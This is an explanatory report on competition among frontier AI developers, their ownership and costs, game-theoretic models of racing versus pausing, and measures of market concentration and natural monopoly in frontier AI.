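# Competition and coalitions among frontier AI developers and safety advocates

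## The developers, the safety advocates and the basic terms

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial-intelligence models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, and training is the long computation that finds good values for them. As of late 2026, the companies usually listed as frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and several in China. Safety advocates are a looser set of groups and people, inside or outside these companies, who press for stricter precautions or oversight in AI development. The two sets overlap because some advocates work for developers and some developers describe safety as their reason for existing.

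### The developers

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the operating company, which it still controls, became OpenAI Group PBC, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside the shareholders' financial interest. Microsoft (2025) put its stake at roughly 27 per cent after the restructuring, and Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reported that it had fallen to 24 per cent by September 2026. Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February 2026, and the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion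 in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave its value as $852 billion when it closed its funding round in March. In November its finance chief confirmed a value of $1.25 trillion in a television interview, according to Journal du Net's *OpenAI lève 11 milliards de dollars* (2026).

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. At the listing, Amazon held 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven co-founders organised holds a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial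 stake in Anthropic, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Its power against the founders is uncertain. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic, too, is a public benefit corporation.

Google has a profitable parent company, Alphabet, and does not depend on outside investors to fund its Gemini models. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, pays for its models largely out of advertising income, and Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of its votes. The rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026 in an all-share deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion, according to NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026). Elon Musk was to hold more than 82 per cent of SpaceX's votes when it listed in June, according to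 Digital Journal's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026).

Among the Chinese developers, Alibaba (the Qwen models) and ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) build models inside large internet businesses, much as Google and Meta do. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and turned to outside investors late. Nairametrics reported that in October 2026 it was close to a $12 billion funding round. Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI started with venture capital. Several of these companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters others can download and run. Mistral, in Paris, also releases open-weight models, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML is one of its main shareholders.

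Investments and contracts link these firms. Amazon has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic while selling Gemini to many of the same customers. Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from Musk's company under a contract worth up to $120.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). There is also no settled leader. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes the lead passing from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, though it combines test scores, revenue and press attention, which can change independently.

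### The safety advocates

Research and policy groups produce evidence and proposals. METR, a nonprofit in California, measures what AI systems can do without human help. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety organised a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, wants an international halt to the most advanced AI work. These groups ask for different things, so a developer can welcome METR's tests while rejecting the institute's proposed halt.

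Protest groups work through public attention. PauseAI holds lawful demonstrations and lobbies for a pause, while Stop AI has blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Company employees have leverage because few people can train a frontier model, and those who can know what goes on inside the companies. Some work on safety teams, and some resign and explain why. In 2024, a group of current and former staff, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation.

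Campaign committees are the newest kind. Most are super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. Opponents of AI regulation also have super PACs.

### Fixed and marginal cost

Much of the argument about why there are few frontier developers depends on two kinds of cost, fixed and marginal. A fixed cost stays the same however much customers use a product, while a marginal cost is the extra spending that each additional unit of use brings. Training is a model's main fixed cost, because the developer pays the same for it whether a thousand people use the model or a hundred million. Running the model is the marginal cost, since every answer uses chips and power. Many customers pay for this use by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes (Hindustan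 Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026).

Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 give a sense of the proportions. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute, meaning chips, data centres and the like. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion of this. Training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, and free access for the public accounts for the remainder. Now treat the $5.93 billion as fixed and let the cost of serving customers rise and fall in step with sales, at unchanged prices:

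| First half of 2026, $ billion | Half the sales | Actual sales | Double the sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.15 | 16.29 | 32.58 |
| Training, research and internal use | 5.93 | 5.93 | 5.93 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.19 | 2.38 | 4.76 |
| The two costs per dollar of revenue | $0.87 | $0.51 | $0.33 |

Only the middle column contains real figures, and it leaves out salaries, marketing and many other expenses. Still, the company with more customers spreads the same training bill over more sales, so a small rival with an equally good model must either charge more or earn less.

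Fixed costs don't vary with use, but they can change over time. The same training and research item was at least $1.20 billion a year earlier, so it grew about fivefold. Fixed and marginal costs are also hard to separate in practice, because Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, which makes part of the cost of serving customers fixed in the short run. When demand exceeds that capacity, the company buys short-term compute at a higher price per unit, which raises its marginal cost.

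Marginal cost is also substantial in AI, unlike in ordinary software, where one more copy costs almost nothing. xAI's Grok Bot, an agent that carries out long tasks on its own cloud computer, grew from under 100,000 daily users in early September 2026 to over 600,000 by late October. Its subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, so heavier use by existing customers adds cost but no revenue. On 1 November, after subscribers had started hitting tighter weekly limits, Musk wrote that the cost of serving Grok Bot "was unsustainably high relative to revenue", according to Teslarati's *Grok Bot users hit with weekly limits early* (2026).

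### Racing, pausing and equilibrium

Cost affects how many developers there are. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to analyze how developers behave toward each other. Take two firms, A and B. Each can race, which means developing capability as fast as possible regardless of the state of safety work, or pause until the safety work has caught up. (Pacing is a broader term that covers both slowing down and stopping.) The payoffs below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each pair.

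| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, is that both race.

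Now change one payoff. Let a firm that races while its rival pauses get 2 instead of 4.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing. But if B pauses, A now prefers to pause, since 3 beats 2. There are therefore two equilibria, one in which both firms race and a better one in which both pause. Reaching the better one is a coordination problem, of a kind game theorists call a stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is worthless without a penalty for breaking it, because each firm gains by racing even if it fully trusts the other to pause. In the coordination problem, trust is enough, provided each firm can check what the other is doing.

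One reason the payoff for racing alone could shrink is that racing endangers the racer itself. Suppose that racing brings a probability *p* of an accident that leaves every firm with −6 instead of its payoff in the first table. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, on average. That falls below 3 once *p* exceeds 10 per cent, and at 20 per cent it equals 2, the figure in the second table. The accident would also hit a cautious firm, so the other payoffs drop whenever anyone races. At 20 per cent, two racers expect 0.4 each, and a firm that pauses beside a racer expects −0.4. Racing therefore remains the better reply to a racing rival, assuming that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer pushed the chance of an accident from 20 to above 30 per cent, pausing would be the better choice whatever the rival did.

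Each firm acts on the probability that its own managers believe. Suppose A's managers put it at 5 per cent and B's at 20 per cent. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 to A, more than a joint pause, so A races whatever B does. B knows this and races too, so one confident firm is enough to undo the better equilibrium.

Outsiders cannot easily tell which game the developers are in. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a commitment to admit outside evaluators unilaterally but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Pausing alone is a firm's worst outcome in both tables, so a firm in either game could say it will slow down only if the others do. In the coordination problem it could say so in good faith, while in the prisoner's dilemma it could intend to keep racing after the others stopped.

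The firm that collects 4 in the first table is a free rider because it benefits from another firm's restraint without restraining itself. Free riding is harder to prevent with more players. Suppose there are ten firms, and a firm that pauses loses 3 but makes the world safer by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten. The pause creates 10 in benefits, but the firm receives only 1, so it does not pause. If all ten paused, each would come out 7 ahead. Safety advocates face a similar problem, because a law that one group wins through years of lobbying benefits every group that wanted it, including those that did not lobby.

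### Three meanings of coalition

The word coalition covers three different things in debates about AI, and an argument about one of them often fails for the others.

An agreement between competitors is a deal among developers, for instance to delay training until certain tests exist. Its members remain rivals and may profit by breaking the agreement, so the payoff tables above apply directly. Competition law also applies, since courts closely examine agreements between rivals to hold back a product.

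Advocacy groups in an alliance pool money, names and expertise behind a shared demand. They do not sell competing products, so the strain between them comes from disagreement over what to demand and from competition for donors and credit. A group that wants mandatory testing and a group that wants a halt to development can sign the same letter and later disagree over a bill that requires only testing.

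A bloc of voters or legislators succeeds if it reaches a majority or is large enough to block one. Its members only need to agree on how to vote. A senator worried about children's use of chatbots and another worried about human extinction can help defeat the same bill without settling which of them is right.

How concentrated is the market for frontier models, and do high fixed costs push it toward a single firm? Can the cloud companies and chipmakers that supply the developers also put pressure on them? Why have some challengers lasted while others were absorbed by larger companies? Would having fewer rivals make developers more careful, or only reduce the pressure on them to be careful? Could developers keep an agreement to slow down? What unites or divides safety advocates? Do theories that economists and political scientists built for shops, parties and voters apply to AI firms and AI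 policy? The 2026 US elections, in which both sides of the argument over regulation spent heavily, offer a first test of whether those theories apply.

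## How concentrated the market for frontier models is

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales, usage or capacity. Economists usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. If four firms hold 40, 30, 15 and 15 per cent of a market, the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 225 = 2,950. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal firms score 100. Squaring gives big firms extra weight, so the leader in this example has 40 per cent of the market but accounts for 54 per cent of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 3.4.

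US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its HHI exceeds 1,800. A market of five equal firms, with an HHI of 2,000, meets that definition, but a market of six, at 1,667, does not. Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it leaves the market above 1,800 and raises the HHI by more than 100 points. The rise equals twice the product of the merging firms' shares. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, the HHI would rise by 450 (2 × 15 × 15) to 3,400, and the firms would have to rebut the presumption. The presumption does not apply to a firm that reaches a large share by winning customers.

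The threshold is a convention. The authorities used 1,800 from 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned to 1,800 in 2023, so a market with an HHI of 2,000 would have changed category twice even if no firm in it changed size. They were still using the 2023 guidelines in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

### Where the market ends

Calculating market shares requires first deciding which products belong in the market. Competition authorities try to include the products that customers would switch between, but these are hard to identify for AI models. In a hypothetical example, firm A has 70 per cent of coding model sales and 10 per cent of chatbot sales, firm B has the reverse, and two small firms each have 10 per cent of both. Coding and chatbots then each have an HHI of 5,200. If they are counted as a single AI market, with both halves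 the same size, A and B hold 40 per cent each and the HHI falls to 3,400, even though customers have no new options.

Open-weight models raise the same difficulty. Since January 2026 they have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average, according to the research group Epoch AI. That lag might rule them out for a company that hunts for software flaws, but a company that sorts invoices might accept it and so have a dozen more suppliers to choose from.

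### Counting models

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated HHIs along the whole AI supply chain, from minerals to finished models, using data as of July 2026. The table shows a selection of these scores, and its last column converts each score into the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it.

| What the index counts | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized participants |
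|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | not given | about 490 | 20 |
| Usage on the OpenRouter platform, by provider | 19% | 1,149 | 9 |
| Cloud services, by firm | 63% for the top three | 1,410 | 7 |
| High-bandwidth memory, by firm | about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | not given | about 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Advanced chip packaging, by firm | 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |

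The score of 490, which suggests low concentration, treats each developer's share of the year's frontier model releases as its market share. The 2025 sample holds 164 models, so it extends well beyond the handful of companies usually called frontier developers.

Counting releases also gives every model equal weight, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, about 120 times the roughly 4.2 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3.2. Epoch AI labels the Grok estimate speculative, but even if it were five times too high, Grok 4 would still have taken more than 20 times as many operations.

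Concentration measured by revenue can differ just as much from concentration measured by releases. If ten developers each release two models, the HHI by releases is 1,000. If two of them each earn 40 per cent of the revenue and the other eight each earn 2.5 per cent, the HHI by revenue is 3,250. Counting releases can also overstate concentration, because a large developer gains share by releasing several sizes of one model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. On balance, though, counting releases understates concentration, since a model from a laboratory with hardly any customers or chips counts as much as one from a large developer.

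When Akimitsu groups the same releases by country, the market looks concentrated rather than fragmented. The country index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. Akimitsu calls the 2026 figure provisional, as it covers only 23 models, released up to July. A score of 5,539 fits a split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries, and moving a single model from the largest to the second would lower it to about 5,200. In 2025, the last full year, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an index of a little over 4,000. The full-year counts therefore support a rise since 2023, but the jump in 2026 rests on very few models. The country index also has little to do with prices, since companies in the same country, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, compete with each other for customers. It matters more to governments that worry about losing access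 to foreign models.

### Counting usage and computing power

OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models. Akimitsu found that the largest provider had 19 per cent of usage on the platform on 20 July 2026 and no other reached 16. Akimitsu's HHI of 1,149 is a slight underestimate because it leaves out providers that the platform did not list by name.

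The bigger problem is that OpenRouter's users don't represent the whole market. People who sign up want to switch between models, and many of them care about price. The data leave out people who use the ChatGPT app and businesses with direct contracts, such as a bank that buys from Anthropic. The data also lean heavily towards open models. Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 per cent of the platform's activity in July, but the investor Tunguz, who follows the same rankings, wrote in June that open models still accounted for only a fraction of all inference (the running of models for users).

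Shares on OpenRouter also change quickly. On a 2025 leaderboard, xAI was first with 28.6 per cent of tokens, ahead of Google with 19.6, Anthropic with 13.2 and OpenAI with 9.5. Together with the smaller shares listed, these give an HHI of about 1,560, roughly 400 points above the July 2026 figure. In October 2026, Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro took in 819 billion tokens within a week of appearing on the platform, and a free model called Flint took in 171 billion. A free model's tokens raise its developer's usage share but bring in no sales, so usage is a poor guide to revenue even within OpenRouter.

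To measure concentration in computing power, Akimitsu used the market for cloud companies, which rent out data centres. The three largest hold 63 per cent of the market, and the HHI is 1,410. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* cites a higher figure, 74 per cent in 2023. Both figures cover all cloud services, including web hosting and payroll systems, and leave out data centres that developers build for their own use. The share of AI computing power that a few firms control could therefore be well above 63 per cent or somewhat below it.

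Concentration is much higher further up the supply chain. Three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, does about 90 per cent of the packaging that joins memory and processor, and ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A single firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models, which is enough by itself to put that market's HHI above 7,300. Akimitsu concludes that the debate about competition in AI has focused on the least concentrated part of the chain. The claim about upstream concentration is solid, because scores of 8,000 would still show high concentration even if the estimates were well off. The claim about models is much weaker, because it depends on a count of releases and on one platform's users, and both probably make the market look more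 open than it is.

### Revenue

Revenue comes closest to what competition authorities mean by market share, but nobody publishes complete revenue figures for frontier developers. The OECD brief notes that market share data are difficult to obtain.

Most of the revenue figures that circulate are run rates, which scale up a company's revenue from a recent month or other short period to a full year. Axios reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic had reached a run rate of $30 billion, its target for the end of that year, about eight months early. Anthropic's later accounts support this. Its revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 equals $32.6 billion a year, and the rate in June was presumably higher because sales were growing fast.

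OpenAI's revenue at that point was harder to determine. Axios reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from businesses, and that, according to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users. Neither report gives OpenAI's total revenue. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about revenue projections, Altman offered to find a buyer for Gerstner's shares.

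Comparing two companies' run rates takes care, even when both are available. A run rate is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a burst of heavy usage or a subscription that the customer soon cancels inflates it. The market is growing so fast that the difference between one company's April figure and another's July figure mostly reflects three months of growth. Companies may also book sales through a cloud partner differently, with one counting the full price and another only what remains after the partner's cut. Audited accounts fix most of these problems, but they come out months later.

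Still, two firms with 60 per cent of the revenue between them are enough for a market to count as highly concentrated. If their shares are equal, they contribute 30² twice, or 1,800, and the other sellers' shares push the total over the threshold. If their shares are unequal, they contribute more. Two firms with 54 per cent between them would already make the model market more concentrated than Akimitsu's cloud market.

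If the market means frontier models sold to outside customers, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably have more than 60 per cent of it. Anthropic led in revenue from businesses in spring 2026. On the consumer side, *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 12,000 AI tools and found that only a few, such as ChatGPT, attract most of the users. The 60 per cent estimate is uncertain mainly because Google and Meta use their own models in products funded by advertising, where a model has no price of its own. Counting that use would lower OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares.

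### How long a lead lasts

Market shares measure concentration at one moment. Two firms could hold most of the revenue today and lose it next year if customers switch to a better model, so economists also look at how often the leaders change.

The OECD's researchers study market concentration using the "AI Economic Frontier", the set of models that offer the highest performance available at a given price. Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10 per million tokens, a second scores 80 and costs $2, and a third scores 75 and costs $3. The first two are on the frontier, but the third is not, because the second is both better and cheaper. The researchers redraw the frontier each month. They score the quality of text models with a weighted sum of four components, according to OECD's *AIKoD data*, so different weights could move a developer on or off the frontier.

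The OECD reported, using data to April 2026, that the number of developers on this frontier had risen from two to eight in three years. André and colleagues had earlier found that cheaper and better models replaced about 30 per cent of the frontier each month. At that rate, if every model had the same chance of being replaced each month, a model would stay on the frontier for a little over three months on average. The field behind the frontier has also grown, from 9 language model developers in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

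The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it. Both findings can hold because a developer is on the frontier if it has the best offer at some price, even if that offer is a small, cheap model that nobody would choose for difficult work. The eight developers on the frontier therefore don't necessarily compete for the same customers.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into a single score for each model and doesn't take price into account. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, the lead had changed hands 17 times by mid-2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's lasted a little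 over three months.

Those 17 changes are changes of model, however, and successive record-setters can come from the same company. Of the first five that Epoch AI lists from September 2024 onwards, four came from OpenAI and one from Google. Epoch AI's published scores, sorted by release date, show a similar pattern between August 2025 and April 2026. The record passed from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, then to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for about three weeks, and then through four more OpenAI models. The record moved between companies far less often than the seven-week figure suggests.

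The margins were also tiny. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 when Anthropic released it in June 2026, against 161.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The uncertainty range around each score spans more than ten points, so the scores don't reliably show which model was better. OpenAI's long run at the top may have been a series of near-ties that it won by chance.

### What the measures can prove about market power

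The market has many developers, roughly eight to twenty, when measured by model releases, usage on OpenRouter or the OECD's frontier. It probably has two or three dominant firms when measured by revenue, or by capability lead once models are grouped by company. Which measure matters depends on what one wants to know about market power, a firm's ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing so many customers that the change reduces its profit.

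A high HHI does not prove market power on its own, as Akimitsu accepts, citing work by the economist Carl Shapiro. A firm with a large share may be unable to raise its price if newcomers can enter easily or if its buyers are powerful, and shares can rise because efficient firms win customers. A low HHI does not guarantee competition either. If ten firms each had customers who could not leave, all ten could charge more.

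The number of releases shows that many organisations can enter the market with a model good enough for Epoch AI's list, but not that customers would switch to those models if OpenAI raised its prices. OpenRouter's data are better evidence on switching, since its users do change models, often within a week. But these users are also the hardest for a developer to exploit, and their behaviour is weak evidence of what a company that has built its software around one supplier would do.

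Some evidence suggests that ordinary companies are not locked in to one AI provider. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is GenAI Heading for a Tech Monopoly?* reports a May 2025 survey of 323 business leaders, most of whom used several providers at once (multi-homing). Several corporate buyers told Axios in 2026 that they avoided long commitments to one model so that they could switch. But a company can subscribe to several services and still run nearly all its important work on one, and the survey predates much of the growth in AI agents, which are more deeply integrated into a customer's systems than chatbots are.

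The most capable model changes often, which limits how long a developer can charge extra for having it. This turnover is weaker evidence of competition than it looks, because customers don't seem to buy on general capability alone. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business revenue after its coding tool became popular, while OpenAI and Google led Epoch AI's capabilities index. A firm could therefore have market power in coding even when the overall lead changes every few weeks.

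Revenue shares would be the most informative measure if they covered several years. Steady shares while the best model kept changing would suggest that customers were stuck. Anthropic gained on OpenAI within months between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, which suggests that they aren't. The evidence so far suggests that two or three firms sell most of the frontier AI that outside customers pay for, and that none of them has yet shown it can keep those customers when a rival makes a better offer. A direct test would be how many customers leave after one developer raises its prices and its rivals don't.

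## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more. Water supply is the textbook case, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets. Governments often allow natural monopolies and regulate their prices, while they try to prevent or break up other monopolies. If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, the present rivalry among developers may be temporary.

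### Subadditive cost

Economists define natural monopoly by a property of costs called subadditivity. Write C(Q) for the cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if, for every division of Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If a firm has a fixed cost F and a constant marginal cost c, its total cost of producing Q units is C(Q) = F + cQ. A single firm pays F + cQ to serve the whole market, while two firms pay a total of 2F + cQ because each needs its own model. The difference is F, so any market with a fixed cost above zero meets this test for a natural monopoly, whether it is for railways or mobile-phone games.

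Limits on capacity can keep a market from being a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, give the example of a ping-pong ball factory. If one factory can make all the balls the world wants, a second is wasteful. But if that factory is at capacity and customers want more, a newcomer may be able to build the next one for less than the incumbent could. The example fits AI badly, because a developer that runs out of capacity needs more chips but can copy its trained model at almost no cost, while a newcomer has to train its own.

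Frontier AI qualifies as a natural monopoly under the simple cost function, but so does nearly everything else with a development cost. McNish (2026) argues instead that the strict definition is too narrow, making natural monopoly "a unicorn" with no real-world cases, and proposes a five-part test for deciding what to regulate. Either way, the useful questions are how much a second firm's fixed cost adds to the total and whether that firm can earn it back.

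### The argument for natural monopoly

Narechania (2022), in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, brought the idea to AI before ChatGPT made the industry famous. Two later works apply similar reasoning to foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies adapt to particular jobs. One is by legal scholars, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, and the other by an economist and a technology researcher, Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*. Between them they rely on four premises:

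- Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so the cost per answer falls as use grows.
- One model can do many jobs, from checking code to planning holidays, so a general model spreads its training cost over many industries. Economists call this economies of scope.
- Customers' use of a model produces data that can improve it, and a better model attracts more customers.
- Advanced chips and skilled researchers are scarce, and the leading developers already have them.

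Narechania and Sitaraman conclude that some fields, and perhaps many, have room for only one or a few foundation models. Korinek and Vipra are more cautious. They describe the market of November 2024 as fiercely competitive, with 16 developers having surpassed the original GPT-4, which had no rival when they wrote their first draft 14 months earlier. But they worry that the market may follow the path of digital platforms, where a few survivors started to earn monopoly profits after years of rapid entry and heavy losses.

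This comparison weakens Goldstein and Salib's first reply, that AI firms compete hard today. A natural monopoly can look very competitive while investors are still funding the competing firms. If two ping-pong factories sell identical balls, each keeps undercutting the other until the price covers only the marginal cost, and neither recovers the cost of its building.

Economies of scope also don't show that frontier AI is a natural monopoly. They explain why a general model can beat a specialist that has to train a model for one trade, but not how many general models there will be.

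### Fixed cost against demand

Goldstein and Salib's main response on cost is that a fixed cost is large or small only relative to demand. They put GPT-4's training at roughly $100 million and repeat speculation that GPT-5's cost about $1 billion. They compare these figures with roughly $5 billion a year to run ChatGPT and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. Using their round figures of $1 billion in fixed costs and $5 billion in marginal costs, one firm could serve the market for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion, or 17 per cent more. Narechania himself accepted that software's fixed costs are modest next to those of a power grid, and that competition in software is therefore less wasteful.

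Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 are much less favourable to this answer. Anthropic spent $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, and $2.38 billion on the computing that serves its customers. If a second firm had to repeat the $5.93 billion to share the same customers, the total cost would rise from $8.31 billion to $14.24 billion, or by 71 per cent. Anthropic's fixed cost is two and a half times its marginal cost, compared with a fifth in Goldstein and Salib's figures.

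The two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. Goldstein and Salib count one training run, whereas Anthropic's spending includes experiments and work on models it has yet to sell. A monopolist might do much less of that work. A second developer's research also doesn't entirely duplicate the first's, since experts disagree about which methods will succeed and different companies pursue different ones. Still, the $1 billion figure understates the cost of staying near the frontier, because a newcomer must pay for research as well as for one successful training run.

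### Falling costs and fast followers

Goldstein and Salib put more weight on fast followers, firms that reach the leader's level of capability some months after it does and at much lower cost. They give two reasons to expect following to stay cheap.

One reason to doubt that frontier AI is a natural monopoly is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI researchers estimate that training costs halve every eight months. If the cost of laying railway track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built a second line a few years later for a small fraction of the first line's cost.

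The estimate does not by itself support their stronger claim that matching the best model six months later is cheap. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million would cost $59 million after six months and $35 million after a year, and the cost would take about 27 months to fall to a tenth. Some other factor must explain how a developer only six months behind could match the best model cheaply.

Their other reason is the power law that links computing power to capability. Under a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the result by the same, usually much smaller, factor. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.1. Ten times the computing power cuts errors by about 21 per cent, and halving them takes roughly a thousand times as much. A model built with a tenth of the leader's budget makes only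 about 26 per cent more errors. Large differences in spending therefore produce small differences in capability, and the follower can charge less.

DeepSeek is the standard example. It reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million to train less than two years earlier. Analysts at SemiAnalysis objected that the $5 million left out the research that made the training run so cheap. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now reproduce V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has already done the research.

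The reply makes the comparison valid, but it doesn't show that imitation is profitable. DeepSeek gives V3 away, so a firm that spends $5 million on an equivalent can't charge much for it. To make money, the firm needs a model better than the free ones, which requires its own research. Cheap imitation still limits what the leader can charge for old capabilities, even though the imitator earns little from it.

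More recent models give better evidence that followers need far less computing power. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, against 150.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing power. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 five months after Grok 4's release, with less than a hundredth of the estimated computing power. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both speculative, but the differences are too large to come from measurement error alone. They are also far larger than they would be if the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved every eight months. Followers probably gain from knowing which methods worked, and some may train on the leader's outputs, a technique called distillation.

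### How far behind the followers are

Goldstein and Salib claim that open-weight developers regularly offer what would have been a frontier model six months earlier. Researchers check this by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used Artificial Analysis's index of model performance and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. This method measures only gaps that have already closed, so it doesn't show how long an open model would need to reach Claude Fable 5's score of 60 on the same index, where GLM-5.2 scored 51.

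The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made its own comparison of open-weight models with the frontier on hacking and other computer-security skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a figure for the lag in general capability, taken from outside data, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists lags for several kinds of work.

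| Ability | Date of the estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 |
| General, AISI | December 2025 | 4 to 8 |
| General, Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 |
| Computer security, AISI | most of 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| Computer security, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Judging furniture assembly from photos, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Computer security, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

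Six months is a fair summary of these figures, but they may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's estimate of four months could be nearly eight. The paper also notes that private tests could overstate the gap, because some of the companies that host open models run them badly, which lowers the models' scores.

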